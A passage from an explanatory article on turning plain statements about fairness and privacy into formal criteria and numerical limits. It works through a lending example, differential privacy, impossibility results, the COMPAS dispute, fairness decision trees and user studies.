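# Translating what people say about fairness and privacy into formal criteria and numerical limits

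## What do stakeholders say, and what do the formal definitions require?

Banks, employers and public agencies use automated decision systems to sort applicants, and they publish statistics about the people in their records. Researchers have developed mathematical conditions for fairness and privacy that such systems can meet or fail. Stakeholders, meaning the people a system affects and those responsible for it, seldom use these terms. They say that the system should treat groups equally or keep their data safe. Software cannot enforce such a statement until someone translates it into a formal condition with a numerical limit.

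A hypothetical lender uses a statistical model to approve or reject applications and publishes figures about its customers every year. Its managers say, "Treat both groups of applicants equally, keep customer data safe, and make no more bad loans than now." An applicant says, "If I would pay the money back, I should have the same chance as anybody else, and nobody should find out about my debts." The regulator says, "Approval rates should not differ much between the groups, and published figures should not expose any customer." The managers, the applicant and the regulator are asking for different things, although their requests sound similar.

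A usable translation of any of these sentences has four parts: a formal criterion; the people the lender compares or protects (which groups and, for privacy, how much of one person's data the guarantee covers); a number for the largest acceptable gap or leak; and an order of priority for cases where the demands conflict. The regulator says "not differ much" without giving a number, and the managers make three demands without ranking them.

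*FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a framework for letting non-specialists choose between models, records such a translation as a "policy tuple", a machine-readable record with six entries, (F, Δ, ε, A, M, π). F is the fairness criterion, Δ the disparity limit, ε the privacy budget, A the sensitive attributes (such as sex or race) that define the groups, M the performance requirement and π the priority rule. The tuple more or less contains all four parts. But the step that builds it from a stakeholder's words fills in only F, Δ, ε and M, so someone else has to specify the groups and the priorities. The tuple also has no entry for what the privacy guarantee covers, which matters as much as ε.

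### Fairness criteria and a worked example

Write Ŷ = 1 when the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 when the applicant would in fact repay, and G for the applicant's group. The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) then stands for the share of group A that the model approves; whatever follows the vertical bar narrows down the people under consideration. The criteria draw on four rates, each of which the lender computes separately for every group g:

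- The selection rate is the share of the group that gets a loan: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g).
- The base rate is the share of the group that would repay: P(Y = 1 | G = g).
- The true positive rate is the share of the group's repayers who get a loan: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g).
- The false positive rate is the share of the group's defaulters who get a loan: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g).

Each fairness criterion demands that some such share be equal across groups.

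- Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equalized odds asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity turns the condition around and asks that approved applicants be equally likely to repay: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

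Demographic parity is also called statistical parity. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues examined it under that name in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) and judged it insufficient by itself. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

Now suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply to the lender, and that its model produces these results:

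| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Would default | 400 | 700 |
| Repayers approved | 480 | 240 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 | 140 |
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved who repay | 86% | 63% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, and therefore equal opportunity. Applicants who would repay have the same 80% chance of a loan in either group, which is what the applicant asked for. The regulator concludes that the model fails demographic parity, because it approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B. It also fails predictive parity, because 480 of the 560 loans in group A are repaid, compared with 240 of the 380 in group B.

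Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy than equalized odds. If the model had approved 280 defaulters in group B instead of 140, the false positive rate there would be 40%. The model would then violate equalized odds but still satisfy equal opportunity, which places no condition on people who default.

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which outcome is labelled positive. In lending, the positive decision is the one people want, and a false positive is a loan to somebody who defaults. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studies scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with "high risk" as the positive label. A false positive is then a person who would not have reoffended but may get a harsher penalty. So a demand for "equal false positive rates" protects defendants from an undeserved burden in court, whereas in lending it concerns who receives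 loans that go bad.

The criteria also differ in what the lender has to know to check them. It can check demographic parity from its decisions and the applicants' group membership alone. Checking the other three requires Y, and a real lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. We know that 120 rejected applicants in group A would have repaid only because the example is invented.

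The example illustrates Hardt, Price and Srebro's two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could choose carefully in group A and lend more or less at random in group B, and it would still pass if it approved the same percentage of each. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill will, when the lender has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity can forbid a perfect model. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would select 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so it would fail even though it satisfies equalized odds. This objection is strongest where Y reliably records what people deserve. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending but well suited to hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

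The failure of predictive parity in the example is not an accident of the numbers. Chouldechova gives an identity that ties the quantities together within any group. With p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV ("positive predictive value") for the share of approved applicants who repay, it reads:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group B this gives 0.3/0.7 × 140/240 × 0.8 = 0.2, matching the table. To raise group B's PPV to group A's 86% while keeping the true positive rate at 80%, the lender would have to approve 40 defaulters in group B instead of 140. That would lower the group's false positive rate to 5.7% and break equalized odds. When base rates differ, an imperfect model of any practical use cannot satisfy both equal PPV and equalized odds.

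Real systems rarely achieve exact equality, so a criterion comes with a disparity limit. The lender can state the gap in selection rates as a difference (18 percentage points) or as a ratio (38/56, or 0.68). The choice matters when rates are low. For example, approval rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5.

The order of priority starts to matter once there is a limit. Suppose the lender reads the regulator's sentence as demographic parity with Δ = 0.05, a gap in approval rates of at most five percentage points. With group A at 56%, group B has to reach 51%, which means 510 approvals instead of 380. Only 60 repayers in group B are still without a loan, so at least 70 of the 130 extra loans would go bad, and the managers wanted no more bad loans than now. The lender could instead cut approvals in group A from 560 to 430. Only 80 of its current borrowers there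 are defaulters, so at least 50 of the 130 people it newly rejects would have repaid. The true positive rate in group A would fall to 72% at best, against 80% in group B, which would not meet the applicant's demand. None of the three sentences specifies which demand should give way. Sanchez and colleagues mention a "constraint-first" rule, under which the lender discards every model outside the fairness and privacy limits and picks the best performer of the rest. That is a reasonable default for a regulator, but managers may well disagree.

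### Differential privacy

The three sentences on privacy all express a worry that somebody will learn something about a particular customer. Removing names does not prevent this, because an outsider can match the remaining details against other records. Publishing only totals does not prevent it either. If the lender reports exactly 140 defaulters among its borrowers in group B, an outsider can find out whether one of those borrowers defaulted by subtraction if they already know which of the others did.

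Differential privacy answers this with randomness. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006, at first under the name "indistinguishability". The updated version, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gives the definition as follows. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except that one contains one more person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

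P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Since D and D′ can swap places, the bound works in both directions. If ε is small, then whatever the lender publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing without any given customer's record. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most 1.11 when ε = 0.1, 2.72 when ε = 1, and about 22,000 when ε = 10. The definition does not specify a value for ε. Dwork and colleagues call it "a parameter chosen by policy", and Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) observe in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* that practitioners still have no standard way of choosing it.

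A survey technique from the 1960s shows the mechanism in its simplest form. The lender wants to know how many of 1,000 customers have missed a payment to some other company. Each customer flips a coin in private. On heads, the customer answers truthfully. On tails, the customer flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A customer who has missed a payment therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Any individual "yes" may be due to the coin, but the lender can still estimate the total. If 200 customers have missed a payment, the lender should expect 150 + 200 = 350 "yes" answers. It subtracts the 250 expected from the second coin flips and doubles the remainder, which gives 200. The coin flips make this estimate less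 accurate, giving it a standard deviation of about 27.

If customers are willing to give the lender their true answers, the lender can do much better by adding noise once, to the total. This method, called the Laplace mechanism, first requires the sensitivity S(f) of the statistic f, which is the most that one person's data can change the result. For a count of people, the sensitivity is 1. The lender then draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, using a scale of S(f)/ε, and adds it to the true value. For a count, the scale is 1/ε, and the noise has density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|) at y. If two databases differ by one person, their true counts differ by at most 1. The noise values that would produce the same published figure therefore also differ by at most 1, and over that distance the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the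 definition requires.

Suppose the lender publishes the count of 140 bad loans in group B this way. With ε = 1, the published figure falls within 3 of the truth 95% of the time; with ε = 0.1, it falls within 30. The noise does not depend on how many people the lender counts, so the same ε makes figures for small groups less accurate relative to their size. An error of 30 would badly distort a figure of 140 but hardly affect one of 14,000. At the survey's ε of 1.1, the standard deviation of the noisy count is about 1.3, compared with 27 for the coin flips, and the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of people.

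Local and central noise differ in whom the customers have to trust. With local noise, as in the survey, each customer randomises the answer before sending it, so the lender never holds the true answer. With central noise, the lender collects true data and randomises only what it releases. Central noise therefore assumes that whoever holds the data does not look at it, pass it on or get hacked, as Near and Darais (2023) explain in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the final version is by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025)). Central noise suits the regulator's sentence, which mentions only published figures. The applicant said "nobody", which might include the lender's own staff.

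Many systems use a looser definition with a second parameter, delta:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The extra term, δ, permits rare events in which the bound fails. Near and Darais describe a procedure that picks one person out of n at random and publishes that person's record with no noise. It satisfies the looser definition whenever δ exceeds 1/n. With the lender's 2,000 applicants, a δ of 0.001 would allow this procedure to publish one applicant's full record every time it runs, so δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

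The privacy unit defines what counts as one person's data, and Near and Darais argue that it often matters more than epsilon. Suppose a borrower makes 36 monthly payments, and the lender's guarantee treats two databases as neighbours when they differ in a single payment. With ε = 1, the guarantee hides whether the borrower missed the payment in March. Over the borrower's whole history, the 36 payments add up to an effective ε of 36, and e^36 is about four quadrillion, so the guarantee offers practically no protection. To cover the whole history with ε = 1, the lender must add 36 times as much noise to a count of missed payments, because one borrower can change that count by 36. An intermediate unit, such as a day, protects what somebody does on one day but not what they do every day.

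Even with the person as the unit, the definition can vary. Pathiraja and Reiter distinguish adding a record from replacing one, and both conventions are in use. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under the adding convention may be only 2ε under the replacing convention. Two lenders that both report ε = 1 can therefore be giving different guarantees.

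Epsilons also add up. Ten releases from the same data at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1, hence the term "privacy budget". This also applies across organisations. If the lender and a credit bureau each publish figures about the same customers at ε = 1, the combined guarantee for those customers is only ε = 2. A translation therefore needs to specify which releases its ε covers, and a lender that publishes every year has to decide whether its budget covers one year or all years. Anyone can process a published result further without increasing ε.

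The lender's separate demands for fairness and privacy can be given similar formal definitions. *Fairness Through Awareness* proposes, as an alternative to demographic parity, that similar people should get similar treatment. One version of this rule uses an agreed measure d of how different two applicants are, and lets their chances of any outcome differ by a factor of at most e^d. The rule becomes differential privacy if databases replace applicants and d is ε times the number of people by whom two databases differ. The paper therefore describes its fairness condition as a generalisation of differential privacy. The hard part is choosing d, because somebody has to decide which applicants are alike.

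Differential privacy covers less than the request "nobody should find out about my debts". Its 2017 restatement gives the example of Alice, a known smoker. A study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, and an observer concludes that Alice is at high risk. The study would have supported that conclusion without her record, so by this definition it did not violate her privacy. Likewise, the lender's figures may show that people with four credit cards often default, and an applicant who has four will be affected whether or not the lender ever had that applicant's data. The definition also doesn't cover theft. An applicant who says "keep my data safe" may be thinking of a break-in, and the lender needs encryption and access controls to protect against that, whatever the value of ε.

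## Which formal criterion does a plain statement about fairness express?

Most ordinary sentences about fairness fit more than one formal criterion. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, counted more than twenty notions of fairness that researchers had proposed within a few years, and found no clear agreement on which to apply in which situation. The table lists five common requests for fairness, with criteria that each could reasonably express.

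| Sentence | Criteria it could express |
|---|---|
| "Equal outcomes" | Demographic parity; equal selection parity (the same number of people selected from each group); conditional statistical parity (equal selection rates among people who match on some accepted factor) |
| "Equal chances for the qualified" | Equal opportunity, if the qualified are those who would in fact repay; conditional statistical parity, if they are those who meet a stated requirement, such as a minimum income |
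| "The same mistakes for everyone" | Equalized odds; equal rates of one type of error only; predictive parity |
| "Ignore gender" | Fairness through unawareness (the model does not receive gender as an input); counterfactual fairness (the decision would have been the same if the person's gender had been different) |
| "Treat similar people alike" | Individual fairness, with any of many measures of similarity; unawareness, if "similar" means identical apart from gender |

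### Sources of ambiguity

*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) gives the example of a job for which ten women and two men apply. Interviewing two women and two men produces equal outcomes in absolute numbers, while interviewing five women and one man produces equal outcomes in proportion, since half of each group gets an interview.

It is also unclear whose outcomes should be equal. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) matches stakeholders' own definitions of fairness to metrics; most of these definitions concern job seekers, but some concern the companies. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. A firm can hire men and women at equal rates, and older and younger people at equal rates, while hiring no older women. *Fairness definitions explained and illustrated with examples*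 (2025), which tests the definitions on a dataset of 225 job candidates, therefore recommends checking many subgroups defined by several sensitive features at once.

"The same mistakes for everyone" lacks a denominator. In the lending example, the model wrongly rejects 120 repayers in group A and 60 in group B. Whether the groups suffer equally depends on the people among whom the lender counts these mistakes:

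| Wrongful rejections per 100 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| applicants | 12 | 6 |
| rejected applicants | 27 | 10 |
| applicants who would repay | 20 | 20 |

Applicants who would repay are equally likely to be rejected in either group. Among rejected applicants, however, the share who would have repaid is almost three times as high in group A. An applicant who complains about unequal mistakes could mean any of the three rows, and the table leaves out the other type of mistake, lending to people who default.

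As with predictions of reoffending, the positive label can mark an unwanted outcome. In Ruf and Detyniecki's main example, a model looks for fraudulent insurance claims, and equal opportunity means catching dishonest men and women at the same rate. A customer who wants "equal chances for the honest" needs predictive equality instead, which requires equal false positive rates. In lending, the corresponding wish calls for equal opportunity.

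The meaning of "qualified" also depends on whether the translator trusts the recorded outcomes. Ruf and Detyniecki borrow two opposing worldviews from earlier research. The first, "what you see is what you get", holds that differences between groups in the data are real and that a fair model should reflect them. For example, a diagnostic tool should reflect the fact that 99% of breast cancer occurs in women. The second, "we're all equal", attributes such differences to faulty data or past injustice, as one might with exam results in college admissions. Somebody who holds the second view and hears "equal chances for the qualified" will conclude that the groups contain equal shares of qualified people, whatever the records show, and will choose demographic parity. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide from Amsterdam, distinguishes the belief that everybody is equal from the belief that everybody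 should be, either of which can support this choice.

"Ignore gender" can refer to the procedure or to its result. Leaving gender out of the data satisfies the procedural reading, but other features may stand in for it. The handbook describes a life insurance model that uses foreign travel but not nationality. If changing a customer's travel history from Italy to Lebanon raises the premium sharply, the model may be biased against a nationality even though nationality was not an input. Counterfactual fairness aims to rule this out, but it requires an agreed account of what causes what, and the handbook warns that people rarely agree on one. A lender that deletes gender from its records also can no longer compare error rates between men and women, so it has to keep the information for auditing even if the model is not allowed to use it.

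The sentence about similar people matches the rule from *Fairness Through Awareness*, which compares individuals instead of groups. *(Algorithmic) Fairness* (Bocconi, 2020) applies the rule to people's skills and points out that affirmative action is then unfair, because it favours one of two equally skilled people. That holds only if similarity depends on skill alone. An employer might regard a candidate who reached a given level despite a poor school as more able than one who reached it with private tuition, and the rule would then allow the employer to favour the first candidate.

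Even researchers merge these sentences. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes* (2020), a study of online hiring, examined comments from participants who had played employers. It reported that 35% preferred "treating similar individuals similarly without consideration for gender", which combines the last two sentences in the table. A participant who wanted employers to make allowance for career breaks after childbirth might accept the first half of that phrase but reject the second.

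In Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald's (2025) framework, a fairness metric depends on how one measures benefit or harm, which groups one compares, which characteristics justify an unequal share, and what pattern of distribution counts as just. "Equal chances for the qualified" specifies the characteristic that justifies an unequal share, and perhaps the pattern of distribution. It does not name the groups, and it rests on the assumption that a loan is a benefit, which is doubtful for a borrower who cannot afford it.

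### Decision trees

One response is to replace the open request with a series of questions. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, present a free toolkit that measures many kinds of disparity at once. When they tried it out on real projects, data scientists and policymakers both complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on which of them suited a given problem. The team therefore designed a "fairness tree" together with policymakers. In the version that *The Fairness Handbook* reproduces, it works roughly as follows:

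1. Do you care about who is selected or about the system's errors? For selection, the tree leads to equal numbers or to demographic parity.
2. If you care about errors, do you trust the labels, meaning the recorded outcomes? If not, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness.
3. If you do, will the decision punish people or help them? Punishment makes false positives the main concern, and help makes false negatives the main concern.
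4. Among which people should the errors be equal?

The tree's last question has three plainly worded versions, with bail as the example. The first, "What are your chances of being wrongly denied bail just given your race?", counts errors among everybody. The second is how likely people are to be innocent if a court has denied them bail, and the third is how likely a court is to deny bail to people who should get it. These versions use the three denominators from the lending table, and somebody with no training can tell them apart.

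The toolkit's own case study shows that the answer can still be wrong. A US city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000. Since the programme would help people, Saleiro and colleagues looked at false negatives, but they considered the false negative rate unsuitable for so few places. On their figures, about 17,600 of the 400,000 would reoffend, and the model correctly picked about 110 of them. It therefore missed more than 99%, and no choice of 150 people could have done much better. The researchers instead used the false omission rate, the share of unselected people who go on to reoffend, and found that it was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people.

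But when a programme leaves out nearly everybody, a group's false omission rate is almost equal to its base rate. The model selected 0.055% of African Americans, and even choosing them perfectly would have lowered the group's false omission rate by less than 0.06 percentage points. The gap therefore reflects how often the two groups reoffend and hardly depends on the model. The tree in *The Fairness Handbook* handles this situation better. When a programme can help only a small fraction of those in need, the tree leads to equal true positive rates, so that people in need have the same chance of help in each group.

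The handbook mislabels the formula for the selection rate as "Positive Predictive Value", which is the quantity that predictive parity compares. A city official who relied on the label would test the wrong criterion.

Ruf and Detyniecki's "Fairness Compass" is a longer decision tree. The first question is whether a policy exists to support disadvantaged groups. If so, only criteria based on selection remain. If not, the next questions are whether base rates differ and whether the model should reflect the difference, whether reliable outcomes exist, and whether some factor, such as working hours in a salary estimate, legitimately explains a gap. Later questions concern the model's errors. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest, as a rule of thumb, equal precision (the share of positive predictions that prove right) for punitive decisions and equal recall (the true positive rate) for beneficial ones. Users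 can record a reason at every branch, which gives the people affected something specific to dispute.

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, shows how a bank with one intention, to improve a disadvantaged group's access to credit, can reach two different criteria through the Compass. If the bank answers that it has a policy of support and that representation should be proportional, it arrives at demographic parity. But earlier research on lending had shown that demographic parity can leave such a group worse off, because more of its members receive loans they cannot repay. To avoid that harm, the bank would have to answer that it has no such policy, that it eventually learns who defaults, and that false positives matter most, which leads to predictive equality. Buijsman concludes that a decision tree like the Compass needs to be based on a theory of justice, and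 proposes that of the philosopher John Rawls, which gives priority to the worst off.

Ruf and Detyniecki present the Compass as an aid to decisions and say that other answers are possible for the same case. But some proposals rely on more agreement than exists. *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021), a plan for showing users the path through such a tree, assumes a "commonly accepted decision tree" that researchers had yet to produce. *FairCompass* (2023) leaves the choice to a person and adds software that searches the data for subgroups the user may not have considered. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree*, a pilot version from Carnegie Mellon University, offers a simpler remedy. Users who cannot answer a question follow one branch to a definition, then go back and follow the other, and finally rank the definitions they reached. This lets them judge the definitions directly, which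 may be easier than answering an abstract question at the start.

### Surveys of statements

An organisation can also ask many people which statements they agree with, instead of guiding one person through a tree. Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, did this at HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht. They wrote 12 statements about a hiring scenario and mapped them to six definitions: demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, predictive parity, fairness through unawareness and individual fairness. The 51 respondents broadly supported leaving out sensitive attributes and also supported equal error rates. They disagreed about demographic parity when base rates differ. Burda and van Otterloo used the answers to recommend requirements for the hiring system.

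The support for leaving out sensitive attributes agrees with *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), in which people rated hiring algorithms that ignore demographic traits as the most procedurally fair. With 51 respondents, though, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the sample is random, so the survey is too small to rank criteria with similar support.

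A larger weakness is that Burda and van Otterloo decided in advance which criterion each statement expressed, and counted agreement with the statement as support for that criterion. If a respondent agrees that mistakes should be equal and is thinking of rejected candidates, while the researchers meant qualified candidates, the survey records support for the wrong criterion. A larger sample would repeat the same misreading. The method shows only which statements people agree with. To learn which criteria they want, a researcher would also have to check that respondents understand the statements as intended, for instance by showing them results like those in the lending tables and asking which are fair.

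### Why the criteria conflict

Respondents can also endorse statements that no employer can satisfy at the same time. Burda and van Otterloo demonstrate such conflicts on an example dataset, but a general proof takes a few lines.

Take a group of n applicants with base rate p. The lender approves TPR × p × n repayers and FPR × (1 − p) × n defaulters. The ratio of bad loans to good ones is therefore

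(1 − PPV) / PPV = (FPR / TPR) × (1 − p) / p

which is a rearrangement of the identity that Chouldechova gives. Now suppose that two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, as equalized odds requires. Then FPR / TPR is the same for both, and any difference in p must show up in the ratio of bad loans to good ones. In the lending example, that ratio is 1 to 6 in group A and 7 to 12 in group B, which is 3.5 times as high. The odds of repayment, p / (1 − p), differ by the same factor: 1.5 against 0.43. The lender can escape only if the base rates are equal or if it approves no defaulters at all, in which case both ratios are zero.

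Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for models that give each person a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, in either group. Repayers should have the same average score in both groups, and so should defaulters. Let y be the average score of repayers and x that of defaulters. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

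p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

Both groups share the same x and y. If p differs between them, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Ruf and Detyniecki consider both exceptions very unlikely in practice.

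### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that gives US judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, as one input to decisions such as bail and parole. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that they were biased against black people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, denied it. These are ProPublica's figures, with medium and high scores counted as predictions that a person will reoffend:

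| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Predicted to reoffend, among those who did not (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Predicted not to reoffend, among those who did (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those predicted to (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica translated "unbiased" as equal error rates. COMPAS fails badly by that standard, because among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe translated the word as predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly satisfies because a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. The company also argued that error rates are of no use to the person reading a score, who doesn't yet know whether the defendant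 will reoffend. ProPublica had itself reported the similar predictive values, but objected that the mistakes affected the two groups differently.

Both sides described the data correctly, and COMPAS could not have satisfied both criteria with such different base rates. But the base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. The identity implies that with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates for the two groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, because COMPAS also gave medium or high scores to 72% of black defendants who reoffended and only 52% of white defendants who did.

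Every row of the table also relies on official records of reoffending. As Ruf and Detyniecki note, the authorities may never catch a person who commits a new offence. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high, and some of the people counted as its true positives will have counterparts in the other group who reoffended but were never arrested. Someone who doubts the records for this reason has grounds to reject both translations.

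### Approximate satisfaction

The proofs concern exact equality, but a disparity limit allows some difference. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the conflict remains even then, because their three conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examined how restrictive this is in practice. On five real datasets, they found that many models met several supposedly incompatible criteria at once when small gaps were tolerated.

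In the lending example, much depends on the limit. Suppose the lender accepts gaps of up to ten percentage points in the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value. It changes nothing for group A but raises its approval threshold for group B, rejecting the 83 weakest applicants it had approved there. If 68 of them are defaulters and 15 are repayers, it now approves 225 repayers and 72 defaulters in group B. The gaps are 5, 9.7 and just under 10 points respectively, so the lender meets all three limits, although 15 people who would have repaid no longer get loans.

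With a limit of five points, this approach fails no matter how well the model separates repayers from defaulters in group B. Group B's false positive rate would have to be at least 15%, which means at least 105 loans to defaulters. To keep the positive predictive value within five points of group A's, the lender would also have to make at least 440 loans to repayers in group B, which has only 300.

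## Which criteria do people choose or write when they are asked?

An organisation that has to choose between conflicting criteria can ask the people affected to choose. It can offer them a list of criteria or help them turn their own words into a formula. Either way, their answers are only useful if they understand the options.

### Do people understand the criteria?

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports two online surveys that tested how well people understand fairness criteria. In the first, 147 participants read about a decision-maker who had to follow a fairness rule. In the hiring version, women had to make up the same share of people offered jobs as of applicants, which is demographic parity in plain language. Participants then answered nine questions about the rule, such as whether it always allowed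 the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants. (It does not, because the most qualified applicants may not include men and women in the right proportions.) The average score was 6.2 out of nine.

In the second survey, Saha and colleagues gave each of 349 participants one of four rules, which were demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false negative rates (equivalent to equal opportunity) and equal false positive rates. This time the nine questions did not work well as a test, because people who got one right were only slightly more likely to get the others right. Saha and colleagues dropped the worst-fitting questions, leaving four for equal opportunity and seven or eight for each of the other rules. Participants averaged 53% on the remaining questions. Seven of the original nine had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would have scored not far below that.

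Participants with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. Equal opportunity was the hardest rule, with scores 11 points below those for demographic parity. The survey described it in terms of qualified applicants who get no offer, and several participants wrote that they did not see why a manager would reject such people. The same criterion is probably easier to understand in the positive wording used by the applicant in the lending example, who wants people who would repay to have the same chance of a loan.

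Asking people whether they understand a rule is a poor way to check that they do. In the second survey, the typical participant agreed that they knew how to apply the rule, but participants' confidence was unrelated to their scores.

Both surveys found that people who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first, participants who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 out of nine on understanding, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. In the larger second survey, the correlation between dislike and understanding was only 0.11, so participants' scores barely predicted whether they liked the rule. Saha and colleagues worry that those who understand least may also be the least likely to protest, but such a weak correlation gives that worry little support.

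### The form of the question

Kandul and colleagues tested part of their framework on 109 science and engineering students in Zurich. In the scenario, an employment agency gives coaching places to unemployed people who a model predicts will find a job afterwards. Each participant saw how the model's predictions turned out for Black and white job seekers, then chose one way to compare the two groups.

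Of these participants, 54 chose directly from four criteria. The other 55 reached the same four criteria by answering two questions. The first was who benefits: everyone who gets a place, only those who get a place and then a job, or everyone about whom the model is right. The second was whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find a job with coaching. The paper's counts imply these choices:

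| Criterion | Chose directly (54) | Answered two questions (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 |
| Equal share of the whole group who get a place and then a job | 4 | 10 |

Kandul and colleagues emphasize the last row because its criterion best fits a comparison of average benefits. They report the increase as significant, but a standard test on these counts gives a probability of about 9% that chance alone would produce a difference this large.

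The shift towards equal opportunity is larger, perhaps because three of the six possible pairs of answers lead there. Anyone who wants to compare only those who would find a job ends up at equal opportunity, whatever they said about benefits. People who answered at random would therefore reach it half the time, and 31 of the 55 people (56%) reached it. Kandul and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are consistent with random choice. The experiment shows that the route to a criterion affects which one people reach, but not that the questions made them think harder. In decision trees such as the Fairness Compass, the number of branches that end in a criterion also affects how many users arrive at it.

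### Choosing from a list

Researchers at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu have run three studies in which people without training in AI assess a credit-rating model. All three use the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features, including savings, credit history and whether the applicant has a telephone. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to predict good or bad credit. It was right about 76% of the time.

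For the first study in *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people who might apply for a loan. In a one-hour session with each person, they used software to explain eight metrics with charts and individual cases. Six of the metrics compare groups: demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalized odds, predictive parity (under the name "outcome test") and conditional statistical parity. The other two, counterfactual fairness and "consistency", concern individuals. Consistency measures how closely each applicant's prediction matches those of the five most similar applicants.

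Each participant ranked three favourites. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, six put counterfactual fairness first, and five put consistency first. Two participants could not decide between counterfactual fairness and consistency, so they are counted under both. Equal opportunity and equalized odds received one first place each, and demographic parity received none.

Participants who favoured conditional statistical parity wanted to compare similar people, for instance managers with other managers. One participant objected that credit history and employment differ between age groups, so matching people on them would not be fair. Five participants raised a similar objection to consistency, doubting that anyone could define similarity without bias.

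The researchers then formed three teams, each mixing people with different preferences, and asked each team to agree on a metric. The first team narrowed the options by majority vote. The second insisted on unanimity and got stuck because nobody changed their mind after hearing the others' reasons. The third held a debate in which two members did much of the talking. All three teams ended up with conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, and the second team also included consistency.

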